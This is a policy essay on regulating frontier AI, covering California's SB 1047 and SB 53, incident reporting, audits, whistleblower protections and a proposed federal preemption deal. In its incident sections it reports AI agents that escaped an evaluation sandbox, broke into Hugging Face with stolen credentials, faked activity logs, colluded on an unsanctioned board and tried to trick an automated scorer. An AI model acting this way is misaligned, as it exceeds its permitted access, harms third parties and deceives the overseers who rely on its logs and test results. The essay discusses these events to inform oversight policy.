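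Marcus suggests outlawing closed AI instead. Every manufacturer would have to share its weights, architecture and training data with accredited scientists and research organizations, as part of a deal with China to treat AI as a public good. Scientists would get more than most open releases provide, but the public might get nothing to download. The proposal would make independent testing easier, but it leaves unclear how the mandatory pre-release tests he also wants would apply to a foreign model already in circulation.

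### Safer weights

Developers can make some open models less dangerous before publishing them, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data. The model then never learns that material, so nobody can restore it just by switching off refusals. Casper and colleagues, who include Bengio, describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons. One team's filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, didn't work, so success evidently depends on how the filtering is done.

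Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A model can help write software without knowing much about dangerous pathogens, but fixing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Someone with enough data and patience can also teach a model what the filter removed.

Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer would first offer the model only through its own servers, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happened. Meanwhile, testers would try to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would. A regulator could require both steps of any developer under its authority, which would delay the release of weights rather than ban it.

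### Preparing for models that will spread anyway

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. They call this policy "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defenses.

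Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience instead. In computer security, that means using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and paying experts who report flaws in other systems as well as tech companies' products. Against biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic biology materials, tracking who gets dangerous substances, and asking trusted experts to try to make such substances with AI's help to find gaps in the defenses. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. They require many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit is harder for the US government than ordering a few companies to stop.

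Resilience and delay work better together than either does alone, because a delay only postpones attacks if nobody makes repairs in the meantime. If a hospital needs six months to repair the faults that a new closed model can find, and an open model catches up in four, attackers have two months to use the open model against faults that remain. A staged release that added two months would close that gap, and so would funding that let the hospital finish two months sooner.

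Software updates can't protect people from fake sexual images, and restricting new model releases does little for victims because the models that make these images are already public. Even Kapoor and colleagues favor restricting the distribution of such images and of models tuned to make them, though not of general-purpose models.

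## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined many of the instruments described so far. It had a compute threshold, tests for dangerous capabilities, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, outside audits and liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a much weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both.

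### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53, but it covered a model only if the computing power had cost more than $100 million. It also covered large-scale fine-tuning of such a model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also lists harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably severe. A chatbot's wrong diagnosis would not have counted, nor would harm from information an ordinary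 person could find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a company would have had to protect it against sophisticated hackers and be able to promptly halt the training run and every copy under the company's control. The company would also have had to write a safety and security protocol and publish it without trade secrets and other sensitive details. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and when the company would order a shutdown. The bill let each company design its own tests, but the protocol had to be precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.

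Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. This would have been close to premarket approval, except that the company would have judged its own evidence, and the state attorney general could have challenged that judgment only in court.

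From 2026 the company would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Operators of large data centers would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for a later one. If the compute cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also award damages.

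### Weaker by August

Early versions were stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described one that included a "positive safety determination", a developer's conclusion that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model. This standard is hard to meet because tests can miss capabilities.

Later versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. Opponents said this meant guaranteeing the safety of every possible use, although the bill stated that the phrase did not mean full certainty. In August 2024 the legislature replaced it with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that the change would probably make safety work less rigorous but the law more predictable, since courts have applied that standard for centuries.

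The legislature also removed the perjury penalty for lying about safety and dropped a Frontier Model Division that would have overseen developers. Critics complained that the bill no longer created an agency, though it still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved changes to the definition of a covered model.

The most important amendment, which Anthropic requested, concerned lawsuits brought before any harm occurred. According to Brookings, the attorney general could now sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text is less clear. It limits fines to violations that cause injury, theft or property damage or pose an imminent threat to public safety, but it lists court orders as a separate remedy without that condition. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, also describes only the fines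 as limited in this way. The attorney general might therefore have been able to get an order forcing a developer to write a missing protocol, but not to fine it for the omission.

The August text also helped developers of open-weight models by applying the shutdown rule only to models they control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had warned that the earlier version would "shackle open-source development". A jury could still have found a developer careless for publishing a dangerous model's weights, especially since, as Brookings notes, people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

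### Who took which side

The best-known catastrophic-risk advocates, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, supported the bill. Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and liked that it let developers design their own tests. Anthropic gave it measured support after the amendments. The company predicted that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and its own Mythos model arrived less than two years later.

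OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. They argued that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models, and OpenAI added that national security was a matter for the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. LeCun, then at Meta, thought many of the bill's supporters had a distorted view of what AI could do in the near future.

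The reliability critics had no common position. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, wrote that the August amendments "broke my heart" but he supported the bill "even in weakened form". He feared that rich companies would easily overcome the reasonable care standard and that lawsuits would take years. But he valued the bill's whistleblower protections, and he thought it would do some good if it made even one company more careful. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, told him that AI developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, but that this duty can't deter developers who don't know about it.

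Marcus also considered the bill too narrow, since it did little about bias, disinformation, defamation or invasion of privacy. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar complaint but opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener, she called it "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored demonstrable risks such as discrimination and fake sexual images. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those.

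Marcus and Lofgren therefore agreed about what was missing but not about what should happen next. Marcus worried that legislators would pass SB 1047 and think they had taken care of AI, but he worried more that if it failed, people might give up, concluding that the big companies always win. That year the California legislature also passed SB 1120, on health insurers' use of AI, and Newsom signed it, which suggests that one narrow bill need not keep others from passing.

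Other leading reliability critics seem to have stayed out of the debate over SB 1047. Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made no widely reported statement for or against the bill. Gebru, a computer scientist who founded a research institute on AI's harms, and Bender, a linguist, are two of the sharpest critics of the industry's claims about language models. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends mostly on how people use a model suggests they would have had doubts about the bill.

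### Does such a law advertise the product?

Some critics think laws like SB 1047 help the companies they regulate. A reader who commented on Marcus's post argued that if a state treats language models as possible weapons of mass destruction, it officially confirms the companies' boasts about how powerful those models are. The reader therefore called the bill "a gift to the industry", and also expected auditors to collect large fees for checking models against dangers that didn't exist.

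The largest companies lobbied hard against the bill, so they evidently did not see it as a gift. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it addressed and that "it's not science fiction at all". The commenter's claim that no model was ever likely to be so dangerous became much harder to believe about hacking in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

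Critics still suspect that AI companies use warnings about their models as marketing, even though doubts about the models' capabilities have faded. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), when OpenAI asked for stricter rules after that attack, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that the request let the company call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

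A law can limit this kind of advertising by making companies show their evidence. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Legislators were mainly thinking of companies that play down a danger, but a company that invented a danger to impress investors could also break the rule.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but accepted much of Wiener's case in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

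Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so strict standards applied to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

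The point about smaller models is reasonable, but it supports covering more models, not exempting the largest ones. The point about use resembles what many reliability critics say, but rules on use do little to prevent the disasters SB 1047 covers, since attackers won't tell the developer how they plan to use the model. Such rules also would not have covered OpenAI's agents, because the company was still testing them.

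### The California Report

Newsom then asked three academics to advise the state: Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on June 17, 2025. It does not support or oppose any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, call their approach "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and how they manage risk, and outsiders would have ways to check it. They cite the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette makers knew smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers similarly know more than anyone else about what their models can do.

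The group also addressed the dispute over evidence that had divided supporters and opponents of SB 1047. It wrote that legislators should consider both harm that has already happened and evidence from simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Catastrophic-risk advocates need this broader definition of evidence because the disasters they fear haven't happened.

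The group also proposed a system for reporting harm from AI already in use. Developers would have to report what they found, and users could report voluntarily. The group wanted protection for whistleblowers, including those who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, and for outside researchers who test models.

Bengio and Narayanan reviewed a draft of the report without necessarily endorsing it, but its proposals address some concerns of each side. A reporting system, for example, could record both a faulty sepsis alarm and a model that escaped its developer's control. But when Wiener turned the report into a bill, he applied its methods only to catastrophes.

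### SB 53 shrinks

SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 from the start, because it relied on disclosure. In July 2025, a State Assembly committee strengthened it with ideas from the report. The amendments added yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They would also have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability.

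Many of these provisions were gone by September. The table compares both versions with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety protocol and the results of risk assessments | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize risk assessments |
| Scale of disaster | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
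| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must say whether it can | No specific rule |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
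| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

SB 53 also left out the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the rules for data centers. It kept plans for CalCompute, a public computing center for researchers, but the state can build it only if the legislature funds it.

SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal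 use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

The state doesn't decide what a good framework contains, so a company can comply easily by promising little, and it risks a fine if it promises a lot and falls short. This gives companies a reason to weaken their promises, but they can't do so secretly because the law requires them to publish and justify any important change within 30 days. The fine is small even for a company that only just counts as large, since $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue.

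### Sponsors and opponents

Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed dozens of supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Labor unions, privacy campaigners and the children's group Common Sense Media also supported the bill. The list did not include AI Now or Gebru's institute.

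Anthropic supported SB 53 too. It wrote that the bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". If so, the law mainly prevents those companies from cutting back on their existing practices.

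The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless Wiener changed it further. They argued against it by citing the California Report's doubts about basing rules on a company's size. They also objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

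OpenAI lobbied for an exemption from California's rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted it to cover companies that followed looser federal or international guidelines. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, suspected that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

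Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The bill about bosses

Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers when they used software to make decisions about them. It would also have barred employers from relying on such software alone to discipline or fire anyone. Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad and would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

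Newsom's decisions in 2025 are hard to reconcile with his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. In 2024 he objected that the bill's requirements didn't depend on whether AI was making critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, whose requirements don't depend on that either, and vetoed a bill that was entirely about such decisions. Like SB 1047, SB 53 uses size to determine what it covers.

The burden on business explains Newsom's choices better than whether a bill regulates AI by size or by use. SB 53 makes a handful of rich companies publish documents that most of them were already producing, while SB 7 would have affected employers across the state. On the day he vetoed SB 7, Newsom also signed a law regulating one use of AI, companion chatbots.

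California thus regulated the danger that reliability critics considered less urgent and left most employers free, within existing law, to rely on software alone to fire people.

### SB 53 in 2026

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state penalize a company for not following a safety framework that the company wrote for itself. Within weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

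The break-in at Hugging Face that July did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI revealed the attack voluntarily. SB 53 requires a report when a developer's loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The July 2025 version of the bill also included financial or property damage, which might well have covered the attack, but the legislature removed that wording that September.

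SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. But the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company can easily argue that one break-in at another technology company doesn't show a materially greater risk of harm on that scale.

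Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he has a good case. The bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on a model, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It would also have required OpenAI to have reasonable safeguards in place before training began. But the bill's ban on risky uses would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI said it was doing.

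Under both bills, the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so neither could have produced a quick report. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told the company days later.

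On August 21, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to close that gap by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 53, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now claimed to support a law it had not backed until Newsom signed it.

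In September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to form a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). SB 53 is not among the laws listed at the top of Attorney General Rob Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies are complying, because the incident reports they file are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of these reports starting January 1, 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, if any.

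## Measures both groups support

Reliability critics and catastrophic-risk advocates would both like to read the incident reports that California keeps confidential. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan named transparency, auditing, and safe harbors for safety research as measures that people on either side can support. Safe harbors protect outside testers from punishment by the companies they test. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice made a similar argument in 2023, when they urged Congress to reject a "false choice" between documented harms and possible catastrophes.

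Kapoor and Narayanan complained that this agreement had produced no concrete federal action. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, including one on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor.

Reliability critics want these measures to show how often a product is wrong and whom it hurts, while catastrophic-risk advocates want them to show what the most capable models can do and whether their developers can control them. The state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly address the second group's questions.

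### What companies publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, with basic facts such as its release date, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they explain why. A hospital could not use the report, including the risk summaries that large developers add, to find out how often the model gets a drug dose wrong.

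The FRONTIER Act would require much the same report, in a format that computers can read, so that outsiders can check the claims more easily.

Reliability critics would ask for error rates in particular uses and documentation of training data. California covers training data in a separate law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the California Report, hopes AB 2013 will add some of the transparency that SB 53 lacks.

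Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), which Raji and Bommasani co-wrote with others, warns that a disclosure rule can fail to address the risk that prompted it. A summary of tests for weapons knowledge doesn't help a patient, and regulators can't use a table of dosing errors to judge whether a model might escape from its developer.

### Thirty injuries

The difference is clearest in incident reporting, because a law has to define what counts as an incident. Suppose a medical chatbot built on a frontier model gives wrong drug doses that put 30 people in hospital over a year.

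The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain outcomes, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Latham & Watkins lists these outcomes as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to health includes conditions that require a hospital stay, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The Act sets no minimum number of victims, so each of the 30 cases could qualify.

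Who has to report a serious incident depends on the product. If the underlying model is large enough to count as a systemic risk, its developer reports to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days for serious harm to health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that sell high-risk systems report to national authorities, but that duty doesn't start until December 2027 at the earliest. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves the reporting of most injuries from medical devices, including chatbots sold as medical devices, to the EU's older device law.

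SB 53 would not require a report. Its casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident in which the model helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The chatbot's mistakes hurt too few people, in separate incidents, and through none of these behaviors. Even 3,000 such injuries would not count. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe almost identically, so it would not cover them either.

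### One break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one stronger, unreleased model, were working in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through the company's research computers to one that could reach the internet.

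The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack without outside help and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion was about tricking the test's automated scorer into accepting solutions to impossible challenges. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, but nobody was physically hurt.

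A California official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Since nobody was hurt, only the law's clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied, and that clause excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the test was meant to measure hacking, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

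They think the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same words, so their laws have the same gap.

The FRONTIER Act would close this gap. Representatives proposed the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer would have to report loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. It would have 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could still argue about borderline cases.

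EU law probably covers the break-in as well. According to act legal, developers of systemic-risk models have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. GPT-5.6 was already on sale. OpenAI could argue that the Act's definition requires serious harm, and that access to five datasets wasn't serious enough.

| | Chatbot injures 30 people over a year | Agents break into Hugging Face |
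|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if the underlying model poses systemic risk; device law covers most injuries from medical devices | Probably covered, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California SB 53 | Not covered: too few victims, no single incident, and the wrong kind of cause | Not covered, according to the state, because nobody was hurt and the deception clause is narrow |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not covered, for the same reasons as in SB 53 | Covered, as loss of control |

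### Could one system handle both?

Older industries have systems for reporting both near misses and actual harm. American pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Drug companies must tell the FDA about serious, unexpected side effects, and doctors and patients may report them too. The FDA looks for patterns across these reports.

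The break-in resembles a near miss, and people can learn a great deal from a detailed account of one near miss. Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. But SB 53 requires reports to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a brief notice first and a full account once they had dealt with the problem. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate and to change the list of reportable events as they learn more.

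A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). The board could study a break-in much as crash investigators study an accident.

The chatbot's injuries are more like side effects. People also take wrong doses without any help from AI, so a single case proves little. Suppose an older version of the chatbot injured 10 people a year and a new one injures 30. If the regulator hears of every case, the increase is very unlikely to be chance. But if it hears of only one case in ten, it would expect one report a year from the old version and gets three from the new one. With an average of one report a year, the chance of getting three or more is

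1 − *e*^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.08

A regulator could easily dismiss that as bad luck. The regulator would need companies to look for injuries themselves, for example by contacting users afterwards, and to report how many people had used each version.

The two kinds of report should also go to different readers. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which product hurt people, but a full public account of how agents escaped could help somebody repeat the attack. The FRONTIER Act would have the government publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents. That may be enough for Congress to follow how often developers lose control, but a hospital couldn't use it to compare products.

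One office could probably still receive both kinds of report, so companies would not have to guess which agency to call. It would need separate rules for each kind, covering what to report and what to publish. Developers would report certain events, such as the escape or theft of a model, after a single occurrence, whether or not anyone was hurt. Companies with products in medicine and similar fields would regularly report injuries and user numbers for each product. A single definition based on the severity of harm would not work, because a threshold of 50 victims would exclude the chatbot case and even a threshold of one would exclude the break-in.

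### Who pays the auditor

Reports depend on the company's honesty unless an auditor checks them. California's suit over the break-in alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents.

SB 53 doesn't require audits. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months. For example, if a company promised to test its models for hacking once a year and did so, the annual auditor would be satisfied, but the licensed organization could object that once a year was not often enough.

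Its standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Marcus wanted a regulator to weigh benefits against risks in much the same way, but this standard wouldn't count wrong doses or biased hiring as risks. Reliability critics would want auditors to examine finished products and the people who use them, but these auditors wouldn't be required to.

The developer would choose and pay the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the bill would bar the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and would ban payments that depend on the result. Licensed organizations would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether these organizations are in fact independent.

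But an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave excellent grades to many risky mortgage bonds, and the banks that sold the bonds paid for the ratings. A regulator could remove this incentive by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

The bill would also protect licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed willful misconduct. That might persuade more of them to take on the work, since few insurers would cover such a loss, but the main penalty for carelessness would then be losing the license.

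Refusing payment doesn't make an investigator fully independent either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, took no fee for investigating the break-in, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The limits on what they could examine were a bigger problem. According to Mission Local, they covered 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

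The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer could still restrict the annual auditor's note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits are also part of a proposed federal deal over state AI laws.

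### Insiders and outside testers

An employee may know about a problem that her company has hidden from its auditors. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also set up a way to report problems anonymously within the company.

Like the incident rules, SB 53's whistleblower protection favors catastrophic risks. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of SB 53 itself. Someone who discovered that a chatbot was giving wrong drug doses would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law. If no law sets a standard for the chatbot's accuracy, she may have no protection.

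Even an employee who saw OpenAI's agents misbehaving in May might have hesitated to report it. Unless the company was also violating SB 53, the law would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from what it defines as a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes this threshold as too high. It also notes that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, so a company could drop a testing firm for talking to the state.

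Independent researchers could lose their accounts for testing AI models, because many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a test may require. This could happen to a researcher who poses as hundreds of patients to look for dosing errors, or to one who tries to get the same model to write attack code. Either might also fear a lawsuit.

Kapoor and Narayanan helped write *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. The researchers would have to follow the rules for disclosing flaws, such as telling the company first. Universities or other trusted organizations could vet applicants to keep criminals from posing as researchers.

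The two groups might still disagree about what a protected researcher should publish. A report of a dosing error helps patients most if it names the product and describes the mistake. Instructions for making a model attack a power grid are safer if shared only with the developer and the government, at least until somebody fixes the problem.

A safe harbor also covers only models that outsiders can access, so it would have helped someone test GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the stronger, unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face.

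## The federal bargain over state laws

Most binding American rules on AI come from the states, including those on frontier models, insurers' software and chatbot therapy. Congress could override these rules, which is called preemption, either by passing a conflicting federal law, which would take priority, or by forbidding states to regulate a subject at all.

Federal preemption of state laws makes the two agendas compete. Companies that sell AI nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than 50, and some of their allies in Congress will accept federal duties for frontier models in return for limits on state law. Catastrophic-risk advocates badly want those federal duties. Reliability critics depend more on the states, because Congress has done very little about AI in hiring, housing, health care or chatbots for children. A deal could give catastrophic-risk advocates much of what they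 want at the expense of people reliability critics are trying to protect.

### From a moratorium to a trade

Congress had already rejected preemption that offered almost nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium began as a ten-year ban and covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it could have blocked state rules on hiring software. That December, Congress left similar wording out of the annual defense bill.

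President Trump also tried to act without Congress. He demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and signed an executive order on the subject a month later, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jung concludes that preemption will require a compromise between the parties.

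Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal bargain over state laws in early June 2026. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for people to comment on before a bill is introduced. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her.

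The draft's rules for frontier developers closely followed the state laws. Developers would have to publish reports on new models and tell the government about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and have a federally licensed organization audit them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would become a regulator with $100 million a year in funding. Other parts of the draft covered schools, research and layoffs. For example, employers would have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor.

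In exchange, for three years, states could not pass or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". They would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and laws about what companies do with AI after deployment.

### Where development ends

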